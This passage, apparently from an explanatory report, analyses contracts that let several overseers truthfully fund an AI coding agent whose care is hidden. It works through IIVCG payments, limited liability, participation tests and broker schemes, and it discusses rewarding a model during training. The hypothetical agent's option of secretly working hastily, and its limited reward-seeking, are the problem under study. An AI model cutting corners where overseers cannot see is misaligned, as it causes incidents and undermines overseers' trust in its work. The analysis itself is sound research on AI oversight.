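- Without the regulator, careful work has 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 and hasty work 1.5, so the best is 1.7.

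After a clean result, the developer therefore pays 2.6 − 5.3 + 3 = 0.3. After an incident, the developer's reported value is zero, so it pays 2.6 − 5.3 = −2.7, meaning the agent owes the developer 2.7.

| | Developer | Regulator | Agent receives in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment after a clean result | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Payment after an incident | −2.7 | −3.6 | −6.3 |
| Expected payment with careful work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
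| Expected payment with hasty work | −1.2 | −1.6 | −2.8 |

The agent prefers careful work, which costs 1 and so leaves it with an expected loss of 1, to hasty work, which leaves it with an expected loss of 2.8. The difference of 1.8 equals the difference in declared welfare between the two actions. But the agent loses money whatever it does, so it would refuse the job if it could.

Either overseer's value alone justifies careful work, so neither report changes the decision. Each overseer's expected payment is therefore zero, and the agent bears the cost of 1. If the developer were the only overseer, it would pay 1.3 after a clean result and receive 1.7 after an incident. It would pay 1 on average, so the agent would break even. With two overseers who each value a clean result at 1.5, each pays 0.55 after a clean result and receives 0.95 after an incident. Each pays 0.4 on average, as under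 the ordinary VCG rule, which leaves the total 0.2 short of the agent's cost. An outside source had to cover that shortfall under the ordinary rule, but here it is the agent's expected loss.

An honest overseer gains the same amount whether or not there is an incident. The developer keeps 3 − 0.3 = 2.7 after a clean result and receives 2.7 after an incident, while the regulator gets 3.6 either way. If the developer reported 10 instead of 3, it would pay 1 after a clean result, leaving it with 2, and receive 9 after an incident. With a careful agent its average gain would still be 2.7, but the gain would no longer be certain, so an overseer that dislikes risk has an extra reason to tell the truth.

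The same false report shows how much the proof relies on the agent's best response. Suppose the agent doesn't care about payments and always works hastily. An honest developer still gets 2.7, but one that reports 10 expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. In effect, the developer is betting on an incident at odds that are fair for a careful agent, which causes incidents 10% of the time, but this agent causes them 50% of the time.

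### Who bears the risk

The payments in the table amount to a sale. The agent pays the overseers a fixed 6.3 and receives 7, the full declared value, if the result is clean. Economists have long known that such a sale solves the hidden-action problem when there is one principal. According to Dütting and colleagues, an agent that receives the whole reward picks the action with the highest welfare. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* has the same result for its agent, which chooses the efficient model and token budget when it keeps the entire surplus. Under the IIVCG contract, such a sale is compatible with honest reports from several overseers, even though the price depends on those reports.

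Such a sale requires a buyer that can take a loss. *Buying Opinions* (2022) finds that selling the project works if the agent is risk neutral and has no limited liability, but generally fails if the agent can walk away partway through. Alon and colleagues call the sale a trivial but unrealistic solution, since freelancers don't usually buy projects from their clients and managers don't compensate shareholders for bad investments. It would be an equally large change for AI companies. Dütting and colleagues note that providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by the token or by subscription. Under such terms, the provider is paid in much the same way whether or not the agent causes an incident.

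A smaller w reduces the agent's risk. The designer could replace the reports of 3 and 4 with 1.25 for each overseer, which adds up to the minimum of 2.5. Raising h as well would cover the agent's costs. The table compares the results for the same honest reports.

| Choice of w and h | Agent receives if clean | Agent receives after an incident | Agent's expected profit, careful | Agent's expected profit, hasty |
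|---|---|---|---|---|
| w equal to the reports, Clarke's h | 0.7 | −6.3 | −1 | −2.8 |
| w of 1.25 each, Clarke's h | 0.25 | −2.25 | −1 | −1 |
| w of 1.25 each, h higher by 1.125 each | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The second contract cuts the agent's debt after an incident from 6.3 to 2.25, but it passes risk back to the overseers. An honest developer keeps 2.875 after a clean result and 1.125 after an incident, though its average is still 2.7. Care and haste also give the agent the same expected profit, so it chooses care only because of the tie-breaking assumption. With Clarke's h and a total w of 3, the agent would prefer care by 0.2 and owe 2.7 after an incident. Each further increase of 1 in the total strengthens the preference by 0.4 and adds 0.9 to the debt.

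Hidden actions do not by themselves prevent truthful reporting. All three contracts in the table are truthful, and all get careful work from an agent that responds to payments as the model assumes. The difficulty is that someone must bear the losses. If the agent in the first contract can't or won't pay its debts, it gets 0.7 for a clean result and nothing after an incident. It then expects to lose 0.37 by working carefully and to gain 0.35 by working hastily, so it works hastily. The developer now gains by underreporting. It expects 1.35 if it honestly reports 3 and 1.475 if it reports only 0.5, because the agent is hasty in both cases and the lower report makes a clean result cheaper. The third contract avoids debts by charging each overseer an average of 1.125. Overseers with values of 3 and 4 can easily afford that, but h must not depend on an overseer's own report, so a developer with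 a true value of zero would be charged the same amount and would do better to stay out.

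## Testing whether the scheme can be voluntary and never charge the agent

The externality contract can leave the agent in debt, and an overseer with little to gain would refuse to join the debt-free contract. A contract that avoids both problems must satisfy individual rationality (IR) and limited liability (LL). IR means that an honest overseer never expects to lose by taking part, whatever the others report. LL means that the agent never has to pay an overseer.

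Alon and colleagues prove that only some settings have an IIVCG contract that is voluntary and never charges the agent, and they give an exact test for identifying those settings.

### Why one overseer is enough to make it impossible

The proof uses one overseer and an agent with two actions. One action is free and succeeds half the time. The other always succeeds but costs the agent ε > 0. The overseer may assign any nonnegative values to success and failure. Suppose an IIVCG contract met both requirements in this setting, and let t be what the overseer pays after each outcome.

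1. Let success be worth 3ε to the overseer and failure nothing. Welfare is 3ε − ε = 2ε with the costly action and 1.5ε with the free one, so the agent has to choose the costly action.
2. The agent earns t(success) − ε from the costly action and the average of t(success) and t(failure) from the free one. It chooses the costly action only if t(success) is at least 2ε higher than t(failure). Under LL, t(failure) can't be negative, so the overseer pays at least 2ε.
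3. In an IIVCG contract, the expected payment is h minus the declared welfare of everyone else. Here "everyone else" is only the agent, with its cost of ε, so the payment is h + ε. Therefore h is at least ε.
4. Now let both outcomes be worth nothing to the overseer. The free action is best, and the expected payment is h. Since h can't depend on the overseer's own report, it is still at least ε. The overseer pays at least ε for work that is worth nothing to it, which violates IR.

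The trouble arises because the agent must receive 2ε for work that costs it ε. Economists call the extra ε a rent. To keep an overseer honest, the contract can add only the agent's cost to the bill when the action changes. If the contract instead charged nothing for the free action and 2ε for the costly one, only an overseer that wanted the costly action would pay the rent, but an overseer that values success at 3ε would keep ε by reporting honestly and 1.5ε by claiming to value nothing. The rent therefore has to go into the part of the bill that doesn't depend on the overseer's report, and an overseer with nothing to gain won't pay that part.

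The conflict disappears if everyone knows the overseers' values. Alon and colleagues point out that each overseer could then pay what the outcome is worth to it. The agent would collect the full value of its work and choose the best action, and the overseers would break even.

### A related theorem about a buyer and a seller

The result resembles a theorem in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983). A seller owns an object that a buyer may want, and each privately knows what the object is worth to them. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that, without money from an outsider, no trading procedure can give both parties a reason to be honest, leave both willing to take part, and transfer the object exactly when the buyer values it more. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between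 0 and 1, the outsider must add at least 1/6 on average.

Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, give a short explanation based on VCG payments. When trade takes place, the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's value. The shortfall between these payments equals the entire gain from the trade. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gain is 1/6.

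Alon and colleagues compare their agent to the designer of the trading procedure and the overseers to the traders. In both settings, honest and willing participants may pay in less than the scheme has to pay out. But the older theorem applies only when two people have private information. If everyone knew the seller's value, the seller could post it as the price and the buyer would decide correctly. Similarly, a sole overseer who could see the agent's action could pay 1 for careful work whenever the overseer wanted it. When the action is hidden, the agent must receive a rent, and one overseer with private values is enough to cause the conflict.

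Myerson and Satterthwaite also use a weaker standard of honesty, under which an honest report only has to be best on average, assuming the other party is also honest. With a single overseer there is no other party, so the two standards are the same. Relaxing the dominant-strategy requirement would therefore not fix the one-overseer example.

Both theorems require that the possible values have no gaps. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's either 0 or 3, with equal chances, and a fixed price of 2 works perfectly. A similar exception is possible for the coding agent if it has one overseer and everyone knows that a clean result is worth either 0 or 10 to that overseer. The overseer could pay 2.5 for a clean result if it reports 10 and nothing if it reports 0. If its true value is 10, it gets 9 − 2.25 = 6.75 by reporting honestly and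 5 by lying. The example excludes the values that would cause a problem, which lie between 2.5 and about 5.6. In that range careful work is worth its cost of 1, but the overseer would rather have hasty work for free than pay 2.25 for careful work.

### The exact test

For each set of reports, the test compares the least that the agent must receive with the most that the overseers can pay.

The first quantity, k, is the smallest expected payment that makes the agent choose the best action a* when every payment must be zero or more. It depends on the action and not on who pays.

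The second quantity, mᵢ, is the most that overseer i can pay on average without violating IR. An honest overseer's expected gain is the best declared welfare minus hᵢ. The coordinator must set hᵢ without using i's report, so hᵢ has to be low enough for every valuation that i might have, including the one with the least to gain. This gives

mᵢ = min over v̂ᵢ of { maxₐ [v̂ᵢ(a) + W₋ᵢ(a)] } − W₋ᵢ(a*),

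where v̂ᵢ ranges over all of overseer i's possible valuations. As before, W₋ᵢ(a) is the declared welfare of action a without i's report.

Alon and colleagues prove that a contract with both properties exists if and only if k ≤ m₁ + … + mₙ for every possible set of reports. One direction is immediate: under LL the agent must receive at least k, and under IR the overseers can pay at most the sum of the m's. For the other direction, they construct a contract. Take the cheapest payments w that motivate a*, and give each overseer a share xᵢ of them, with shares that add up to 1 and no xᵢk larger than mᵢ. The general payment formula for IIVCG contracts then simplifies to

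tᵢ(o) = (mᵢ − xᵢk) + xᵢw(o).

Neither part can be negative, so LL holds. The average payment is exactly mᵢ, so IR holds too.

Alon and colleagues show that a designer wouldn't do better by letting an overseer receive money after some outcomes while keeping the agent's total from falling below zero, because the lower limit k already applies only to the total.

Krishna and Perry had used much the same idea for problems without hidden actions. Their version of the VCG rule measures each participant's charge from its "most reluctant" type, the one that gains least from taking part. They prove that this version collects the most money of any efficient and voluntary rule, and that some such rule can balance its budget if and only if this version runs a surplus on average. The test for IIVCG contracts is stricter, because a surplus under one set of reports can't make up for a shortfall under another.

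### How the algorithms run the test

There are usually infinitely many possible sets of reports, so nobody can check them one at a time. Alon and colleagues use linear programs instead. A linear program finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum, given limits on other weighted sums. Standard software solves even large linear programs quickly.

| Linear program | What it searches | What it finds |
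|---|---|---|
| LP1, for each overseer | The overseer's possible valuations | The highest hᵢ that leaves all of them willing to join; subtracting W₋ᵢ(a*) gives mᵢ |
| LP2 | Non-negative payments that make a* the agent's best choice | The cheapest such payments w, and their expected total k |
| LP3 | Ways to divide w among the overseers | Shares xᵢ that keep each xᵢk within mᵢ |
| LP4, for each action | All sets of reports that make the action the best one | The set of reports with the smallest total of the m's |

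The coordinator runs Algorithm 2 before asking for reports. For each action, the algorithm uses LP4 to find the reports under which the overseers can pay the least, then compares that amount with k. Since k is the same for all reports that call for the same action, the algorithm needs only one comparison per action, however many reports are possible.

Algorithm 1 calculates the bills once the reports and the outcome are in. It solves LP1 for each overseer and then LP2, returns "Impossible" if k exceeds the total of the m's, and otherwise solves LP3 and applies the payment formula. A coordinator who skipped Algorithm 2 could get a valid-looking bill from Algorithm 1 in a setting that fails the test, because the failure might occur only under other reports. The contract would then have no rule for those reports, and the proof of truthfulness would no longer apply. Alon and colleagues stress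 in the published version that both algorithms run in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size.

### The coding agent with and without a minimum stake

For the coding agent, LP2 is easy to solve. The cheapest way to motivate careful work is to pay the bonus of 2.5 for a clean result and nothing after an incident, so k = 2.25. Hasty work needs no payment, so k = 0. So only reports that call for careful work can cause a failure.

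Suppose first that each overseer's values can be anything from zero up. The most reluctant overseer is then one that values every result at zero, and mᵢ equals the ordinary externality payment. With values of 3 and 4 for a clean result, those payments are zero, so the overseers can't contribute any of the 2.25. With values of 1.5 each, the payments add up to only 0.8, which is also too little, so the coding agent fails the test.

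Now suppose everyone knows that each overseer values every outcome, including an incident, at c or more. The most reluctant overseer values both outcomes at exactly c, so mᵢ becomes c plus the externality payment. With two or more overseers, some possible reports make every externality payment zero, because careful work would remain the best choice without any one overseer. The n overseers can then pay nc in total, and the setting passes if and only if nc ≥ 2.25. This requires c to be at least 1.125 with two overseers and 0.225 with ten.

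A sole overseer that wants careful work always pays the agent's cost of 1 as its externality payment, so its m is c + 1 and it passes with a stake of 1.25. A second overseer raises the total stake needed to 2.25, because the coordinator can no longer count on recovering the agent's cost through externality payments.

A minimum stake isn't always necessary. The earlier example with twelve overseers, whose favourite outcomes differ, passes the test even though their values start at zero. Each action in that example leads to its own outcome, so the agent needs to be paid only its cost, with no rent. Each costly outcome matters to only one overseer, so that overseer pays the full cost as its externality payment.

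It matters that the minimum applies to incidents too. In the coding example as first described, an incident is worth nothing to anyone. Suppose everyone also knows that a clean result is worth at least L to each overseer. When the other overseers' values are high, overseer i can pay at most 0.9L, so the setting passes only if 0.9nL is at least 2.25, which means nL is at least 2.5. The overseers' values then always add up to at least 2.5, so careful work is always the right choice, and the coordinator could promise the agent a fixed bonus of 2.5 without asking for any reports. If an incident is worth nothing, then, the scheme can meet both requirements only when a fixed bonus would be enough.

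### A contract that passes

Suppose the agent's software is useful to both overseers even if an incident follows, and everyone knows that each values either outcome at 1.5 or more. With n = 2 and c = 1.5, the overseers can always pay at least 3, so the setting passes. The developer's true values are 1.5 after an incident and 4.5 after a clean result. The regulator's are 1.5 and 5.5. Both report honestly, and Algorithm 1 proceeds as follows:

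1. Careful work is worth 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.2 to the developer and 5.1 to the regulator. Its welfare is 4.2 + 5.1 − 1 = 8.3, against 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 for hasty work.
2. If the developer's values were as low as possible, the best welfare would be 1.5 + 5.1 − 1 = 5.6. That is the developer's h. Everyone else's welfare under careful work is 4.1, so the developer's m is 1.5. The same steps give 1.5 for the regulator.
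3. The agent needs a bonus of 2.5 for a clean result, so k = 2.25, which is below the total of 3.
4. Any split that gives each overseer between one third and two thirds of the bonus is allowed. With equal shares, each overseer pays 1.5 − 1.125 = 0.375 after an incident and 0.375 + 1.25 = 1.625 after a clean result.

This contract meets every requirement:

- **The agent chooses the best action.** In total it receives 0.75 after an incident and 3.25 after a clean result. Careful work earns it 3 − 1 = 2 on average. Hasty work also earns it 2, so its choice again depends on the tie-breaking assumption.
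- **Honesty is optimal.** The developer expects to keep 4.2 − 1.5 = 2.7. Any report that leaves careful work as the choice leads to the same average charge. To get hasty work instead, the developer would have to claim that it prefers incidents, for example by reporting 3.5 for an incident and 1.5 for a clean result. Its charge would rise to 2.1 and its expected value would fall to 3, leaving 0.9.
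- **IR holds.** The regulator expects to keep 3.6. Even an overseer that valued both outcomes at only 1.5 would break even on average, although it would lose 0.125 after a clean result and gain 1.125 after an incident.
- **LL holds.** All four payments are positive. The agent can still fail to recover its costs, since careful work followed by an incident costs it 1 and earns 0.75, but it never owes an overseer anything.

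The agent's average profit of 2 is more than the scheme requires. Alon and colleagues describe their algorithm as favouring the overseers by charging them only the minimum needed to motivate the agent, but the payments it computes average mᵢ, the most each overseer can pay. When a setting passes the test with a surplus, the coordinator can use that surplus in other ways.

| Contract | Each pays after an incident | Each pays after a clean result | Each pays on average | Agent's profit, careful | Agent's profit, hasty |
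|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0.375 | 1.625 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Larger bonus | 0 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Lower charges | 0 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The larger bonus removes the tie without raising anyone's average payment, so it is safer if the agent's costs or probabilities might be slightly wrong. The version with lower charges is the earlier debt-free contract, which is now voluntary because everyone knows that each overseer has at least 1.125 to gain.

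### Contracts based on similar valuations

Alon and colleagues also describe a version, weighted IIVCG contracts, that needs no linear programs. It bases each overseer's payment on an estimate of that overseer's valuation derived from the other overseers' reports.

The designer first chooses weights that say how much each report counts towards the estimate for each other overseer. No overseer's report counts towards its own estimate, and the weights on each report add up to 1. The coordinator then lowers every report so that its worst outcome is worth zero, and takes the weighted sums. If ŝᵢ is the resulting estimate for overseer i, the payment is

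tᵢ(b, o) = [best declared welfare with ŝᵢ in place of i's report] − [declared welfare of a* with ŝᵢ in place of i's report] + ŝᵢ(o).

The first term is a maximum, so it can't be smaller than the second. ŝᵢ(o) is therefore never negative, and LL always holds. The agent still chooses a*, because the estimates add up to the same total as the lowered reports, and subtracting a constant from every outcome doesn't change which action is best. Honesty remains optimal because an overseer's report doesn't enter its own estimate.

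Individual rationality (IR) holds if and only if replacing an overseer's true valuation with its estimate never raises the best available welfare, for any overseer and any possible combination of valuations. Alon and colleagues call settings that meet this condition "correlated", although the condition isn't statistical. They give two cases where suitable weights exist. In one, all the overseers have the same expected value for each action. In the other, every value lies in a known range whose top is at most twice its bottom.

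With only two overseers, each one's estimate has to come from the other. In the example above, the lowered reports for a clean result are 3 from the developer and 4 from the regulator. After a clean result, the developer pays 4 and the regulator pays 3. Neither pays after an incident. The developer expects to pay 3.6 for work worth 4.2, so it is willing to join. But if it valued each outcome at only 1.5, it would still expect to pay 3.6 and would lose 2.1 on average. A minimum stake of 1.5 is therefore not enough to make the weighted contract voluntary, although it is enough for Algorithm 1. If everyone also knew that no value exceeded 3, the range condition would hold and the weighted contract would be voluntary too.

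Algorithm 1 works wherever a weighted contract satisfies individual rationality (IR), so the weighted contract doesn't add any settings that pass. But the weighted contract has a short formula that overseers can check by hand, and it guarantees that the agent never pays. That guarantee could make it useful where a law or licence requires the overseers to take part.

### When nobody knows the minimum stake

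The coordinator can't infer c from the reports, because it has to set c before seeing them. A developer that reports 4.5 may well value a clean result at 4.5, but the same contract has to suit a developer that values it much less. If no public evidence rules out a value of zero, the coordinator has to use c = 0, and the coding agent fails the test.

If the coordinator sets c too high, voluntary participation is the first property to fail. Suppose the coordinator assumes a stake of 1.5 but still accepts lower reports. An overseer whose true value for every outcome is 0.5 would have no reason to lie, but it would expect to lose 1 by joining.

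The model assumes that no outcome is worth less to an overseer than staying out, which is worth zero. This may hold for a developer, who may be glad to have working software even after an incident, but a regulator responsible for the damage might prefer that the agent had never run. The regulator's value for an incident would then be negative, and a scheme that requires it to pay at least 1.125 on average in every case could not be voluntary for it.

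The required stake per person shrinks as the group of users grows. With a thousand users, each would need to gain only 0.00225 from every outcome, but the coordinator must be sure of this for each user separately. If a few users gain nothing and nobody can tell which, then c is zero for everyone, and a larger group doesn't help. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement. They prove that, under mild conditions and with independent private values, the chance of reaching an efficient yes falls to zero as the group grows.

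Existing fees can provide some evidence of a minimum stake. A user that pays 0.01 per task before knowing the result presumably expects to gain at least that much. But the scheme would have to replace this fee, because if it charged on top of the fee, the relevant stake would be what the user gains beyond 0.01, which could again be zero.

Even a large known stake helps only if an overseer loses it by staying out. In the worked example, the developer keeps 2.7 on average by taking part. If it could stay out and still use the software, the regulator's report alone would justify careful work, and the developer would get 4.2 without paying anything. Krishna and Perry allow for this by letting a participant's break-even point depend on what happens without it. The coordinator can then charge overseers no more than their externality payments. The minimum stake no longer affects the calculation,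 and the coding agent example fails the test for every value of c.

The coordinator must therefore be able to exclude an overseer that doesn't take part. Shi and colleagues build this into their model for several agents, where the contract decides which principals may benefit from a successful project. A hosting company could exclude a developer or a user by withholding software. But it can't shield a regulator from the consequences of an incident, or stop the regulator from benefiting when no incident occurs.

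If a setting fails the test, the coordinator has to give something up. It could oblige the overseers to take part, or drop LL by requiring the agent's operator to post a bond. An outside sponsor could pay the agent's bonus, which for the coding agent would cost up to 2.25 per task on average. For an AI model, the coordinator might also replace money with reward during training. It could also accept that the agent will sometimes choose the wrong action. Alon and colleagues leave open how much welfare a contract must sacrifice to satisfy both IR and LL in every setting.

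## Funding the scheme and rewarding a model that holds no money

An IIVCG contract sets what each overseer pays the agent after each outcome. If the agent is a freelancer, the money goes to the person who decided how hard to work. A language model has no bank account, so the coordinator must choose what to use as payment. That choice determines whether LL actually restricts the payments and how much money the overseers must raise.

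### Money, reward and permissions

Most contract models of AI services treat the company that runs the model as the agent. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), for example, the user pays a provider, the provider's hidden action is its choice of model, and its cost is the computing power the model uses. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) takes costs and accuracies from a leaderboard of coding agents and designs a contract that makes a provider prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the older Sonnet 3.7. The provider also ends up preferring Sonnet 4.5 to every other Claude model on the leaderboard.

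Limited liability is a real constraint for a company, which has limited assets and can turn down a contract that might leave it in debt. It also changes the optimal contract. In *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026), the optimal contract generally fines the agent when the evidence points to low effort. If fines are not allowed, the lowest payment becomes zero.

Reward in training works differently. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a grader gives each one a number, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the standard formula for the direction of the update:

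E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ].

Here r is the reward for response y to prompt x, and π is the probability that the model gives that response. The reward scales a change that makes the response more likely. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the extra terms cancel. A model that gets 0.7 for a clean result and −6.3 for an incident therefore gets the same average update as one that gets 7 and 0. LL would forbid a payment of −6.3, but it doesn't apply here because a negative reward isn't anyone's debt. The model also can't decline the contract.

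The coordinator can also reward the agent with permissions, such as the right to deploy code without human approval. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) distinguishes decision rules, which limit what can happen, from transfer rules, which assign payments, rewards or penalties. A ban on certain actions is a decision rule, and it works only if someone can recognise those actions. Nobody can recognise hasty work in the coding example, so banning it would not work. The coordinator could withdraw permissions after an incident, but a limit much like LL would still apply, because it can't take away more permissions than the agent has. The threat also works only if the agent values the permissions, and carrying it out deprives the overseers of useful work from the agent.

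The right form of payment depends on who makes the hidden choice. If a company can secretly substitute a cheaper model, as in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, the company needs the incentive, and rewarding the model doesn't help. If the model itself decides how many tests to run, paying the company helps only if the company trains the model accordingly. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, note that an AI agent's response to incentives depends on its training, and that the provider's interests complicate matters. Promising the model money in its prompt may not be a good substitute, since *Artificial Effort* (2026) found that such promises had no significant effect on accuracy.

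### Why the overseers' payments fall short

A scheme has budget balance if the money it collects from overseers covers what it pays out. For the coding agent, externality payments almost never achieve this. When the coordinator orders careful work, each overseer pays 1 minus 0.4 times the other's value for a clean result, or nothing if the other's value is 2.5 or more. Together the payments never exceed the agent's cost of 1, and they equal it only if the values add up to exactly 2.5 or one overseer values a clean result at zero.

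The scheme collects a total of 0.8 when the overseers' values are 1.5 each and nothing when they are 3 and 4, so it raises less money when the overseers care more.

Shi and colleagues give an even simpler case. Two overseers each value success at 1, and one agent can guarantee it at a cost of 1. Under their contract the agent works, but neither overseer pays, because the agent would still work if only one of them reported zero.

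### A broker between overseers and agents

BROCADE, the design by Shi and colleagues, separates what overseers pay from what agents receive. It covers projects with several agents, each of which either works at a publicly known cost or does nothing. The agents who work determine the chance of success, which is zero if nobody works. A broker with no interests of its own runs the scheme:

1. The broker announces how the reports will determine each overseer's payment, each agent's pay and which overseers may benefit from a success.
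2. The overseers report simultaneously what success is worth to them.
3. The agents decide whether to work.
4. If the project succeeds, the eligible overseers pay the broker and the broker pays the agents. Nobody pays after a failure.

With three overseers and four agents, a broker reduces the number of separate payments from twelve to seven. If the broker pays out exactly what it collects, it adds no money, and direct payments could achieve the same results. The broker is useful because it lets the designer work out the overseers' charges and the agents' pay separately.

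For the overseers, truthfulness again requires monotonicity, meaning that a higher report must never lower an overseer's chance of benefiting. Suppose that raising a report from 1 to 2 lowered this chance from 0.9 to 0.5. An overseer whose true value was 2 would need a discount of at least 0.8 to report 2 rather than 1. But an overseer whose true value was 1 would lose only 0.4 by reporting 2, so the same discount would lead it to exaggerate, and no set of charges could keep both honest.

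If the condition holds, the charge after a success is

bᵢ − (1/qᵢ(bᵢ)) ∫₀^bᵢ qᵢ(z) dz,

where bᵢ is the report and qᵢ(z) is the chance that overseer i benefits if it reports z. The formula also works for the coding agent, although hasty work there succeeds half the time. If both overseers report 1.5, the integral is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the developer pays 1.5 − 0.95/0.9, or about 0.44, after a clean result and nothing after an incident. That averages 0.4, which is its ordinary externality payment.

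On the agents' side, the broker has a budget and looks for the team with the best chance of success. It must pay each member that member's cost divided by the amount their work adds to that chance. Finding the best team is computationally hard, and a fast approximate method might pick a worse team when the budget grows, which would violate monotonicity. Shi and colleagues avoid this by listing teams in advance, for budgets that at most double from one entry to the next. The broker then picks the best team on the list that it can afford, so a larger budget never lowers the chance of success.

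### What the broker can guarantee

Shi and colleagues judge a contract by the expected value it gives the eligible overseers. Their benchmark is the total value of success to all overseers, multiplied by the best chance of success that a certain budget could buy.

If the contract doesn't have to balance, the budget can equal the overseers' total value. The contract then achieves at least a constant fraction of the benchmark without excluding anyone. The proof allows a loss factor of more than 6,000, so the theorem mainly shows that the loss doesn't grow with the number of overseers or agents. With a single agent, there is no team to choose and the loss disappears.

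If the benchmark's budget is at least the highest individual value, no deterministic contract that is truthful and budget-balanced can guarantee any fixed fraction of the benchmark. The proof uses two agents and a project that only one overseer cares about. One agent costs 0.1 and adds 0.1 to the chance of success, while the other costs 9 and adds 0.9. If they are paid only after a success, they need 1 and 10 respectively.

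If success is worth 1 to this overseer, the contract can afford only the cheap agent and must charge the overseer its full value of 1. If success is worth 10, hiring the expensive agent would take the full 10 and leave the overseer with nothing. By reporting 1, the overseer would get the cheap agent and expect to gain 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9. A truthful contract therefore can't hire the expensive agent. It provides an expected value of 1, while the benchmark is at least 9, and more extreme numbers can make the ratio arbitrarily bad. A contract could remove the incentive to underreport by hiring nobody when the report is 1, but then it would achieve nothing in that case.

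This benchmark counts the overseers' value but not the agents' costs. In the example, the expensive agent's work is worth 9 and costs 9, so leaving that agent out doesn't reduce welfare. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence against balanced schemes than it first appears. The coding agent example is stronger evidence, because careful work there raises welfare even after subtracting its cost.

Randomising doesn't remove the problem. For any randomised contract that is truthful and balanced however its coins fall, there is a case with n agents where it achieves less than 2/n of the benchmark. Shi and colleagues therefore use a weaker benchmark, whose budget is a quarter of the most that a single price could raise from at least two overseers. Their randomised contract works like this:

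1. The broker flips a coin for each overseer to divide them into two groups.
2. It calculates the most that a single price could raise from each group.
3. The group that could pay more wins, and the smaller of the two amounts becomes the toll.
4. The broker divides the toll equally among as many members of the winning group as are willing to pay a share, judging by their reports. It excludes everyone else.
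5. The toll is the budget for the agents.

The winners can't lower the toll by underreporting, because the other group's reports determine it. With m overseers, the contract achieves at least the benchmark divided by a factor that grows like the logarithm of m (O(log m)). For 1,000 overseers and one agent, the proof guarantees about one thirtieth of the benchmark.

Suppose 1,000 users each value a clean result from the coding agent at 0.01. Externality payments would raise nothing, because no single user affects the decision. If the coins divide the users into groups of 490 and 510, the toll is 4.9 and each of the 510 winners pays slightly less than 0.01 after a clean result. These payments easily cover the agent's bonus of 2.5, and the coordinator doesn't need to know any minimum stake. But the other 490 users can't use the software.

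The contract suits a developer and a regulator much less well. If the developer values a clean result at 3 and the regulator values it at 4, half the time both are in the same group, so the toll is zero and there is no money for the agent. Otherwise only the regulator pays the toll of 3, and the broker excludes the developer from its own product. If the values were reversed, the broker would have to exclude the regulator, which may be impossible.

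### If reward costs nothing

All these results assume that agents receive money. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, instead model an AI agent that has preferences of its own and a designer who adds a reward. The reward depends on the agent's report, its action and the circumstances, as far as an evaluator can identify them. It affects what the agent does but is not subtracted from the human's payoff. In an example that disciplines agents by scoring their reports against one another, they remark that rewards can be increased without limit and at no monetary cost.

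Combining the two papers suggests a cheaper scheme, although neither applies this remark to the broker. The overseers could pay the broker their externality payments as flat charges, while the model was rewarded in training. The reward would have to be at least 2.5 higher for a clean result than for an incident, but no overseer would have to fund it. The limited-liability constraint would no longer apply, which would remove the extra 1.25 that a company protected by limited liability earns on average from a bonus of 2.5. The overseers would still have to cover real costs.

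| Values of a clean result | Overseers pay in total | Shortfall if only the cost of 1 needs money | Shortfall if a company must receive 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.45 |

IR and LL would no longer conflict for a sole overseer. It could pay 1 when it wanted careful work and nothing otherwise, and it would have no reason to lie. The scheme would still run a deficit with two overseers. To cover it in every case, the coordinator would have to know that each overseer gains at least 0.5 from any outcome, which is less than half of the 1.125 needed when a company receives the bonus.

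The calculation assumes that the whole cost of 1 is computing time. If part of it is only a learned tendency to cut corners, reward can overcome that part for free, so the coordinator should leave that part out of welfare. Careful work would then be worthwhile at lower values.

Review is another real cost, because someone has to establish whether an incident occurred before anyone can assign a reward. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* subtracts the cost of inspections from the user's gain for this reason. If review costs the same after careful and hasty work, its cost appears in both terms of the payment formula and cancels out, so externality payments can't recover any of it. A review that costs 0.3 per task would then add 0.3 to every shortfall in the table.

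Timing is also a difficulty, because an overseer can pay after each task, but training happens before the model is deployed. The coordinator would have to either collect the reports before training or train the model on many different bonuses and tell it which one applies. The second method is more flexible, but it depends on the model treating a stated bonus like a real reward.

### Whether a trained model maximises its reward

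The cheaper scheme works only if the trained model chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The model doesn't need anything like human desires. Bergemann and colleagues allow "preferences" to be shorthand for consistent choices, and the proof that IIVCG contracts are truthful requires nothing more. But training doesn't guarantee even that the model will consistently choose the action with the highest expected reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward internally.

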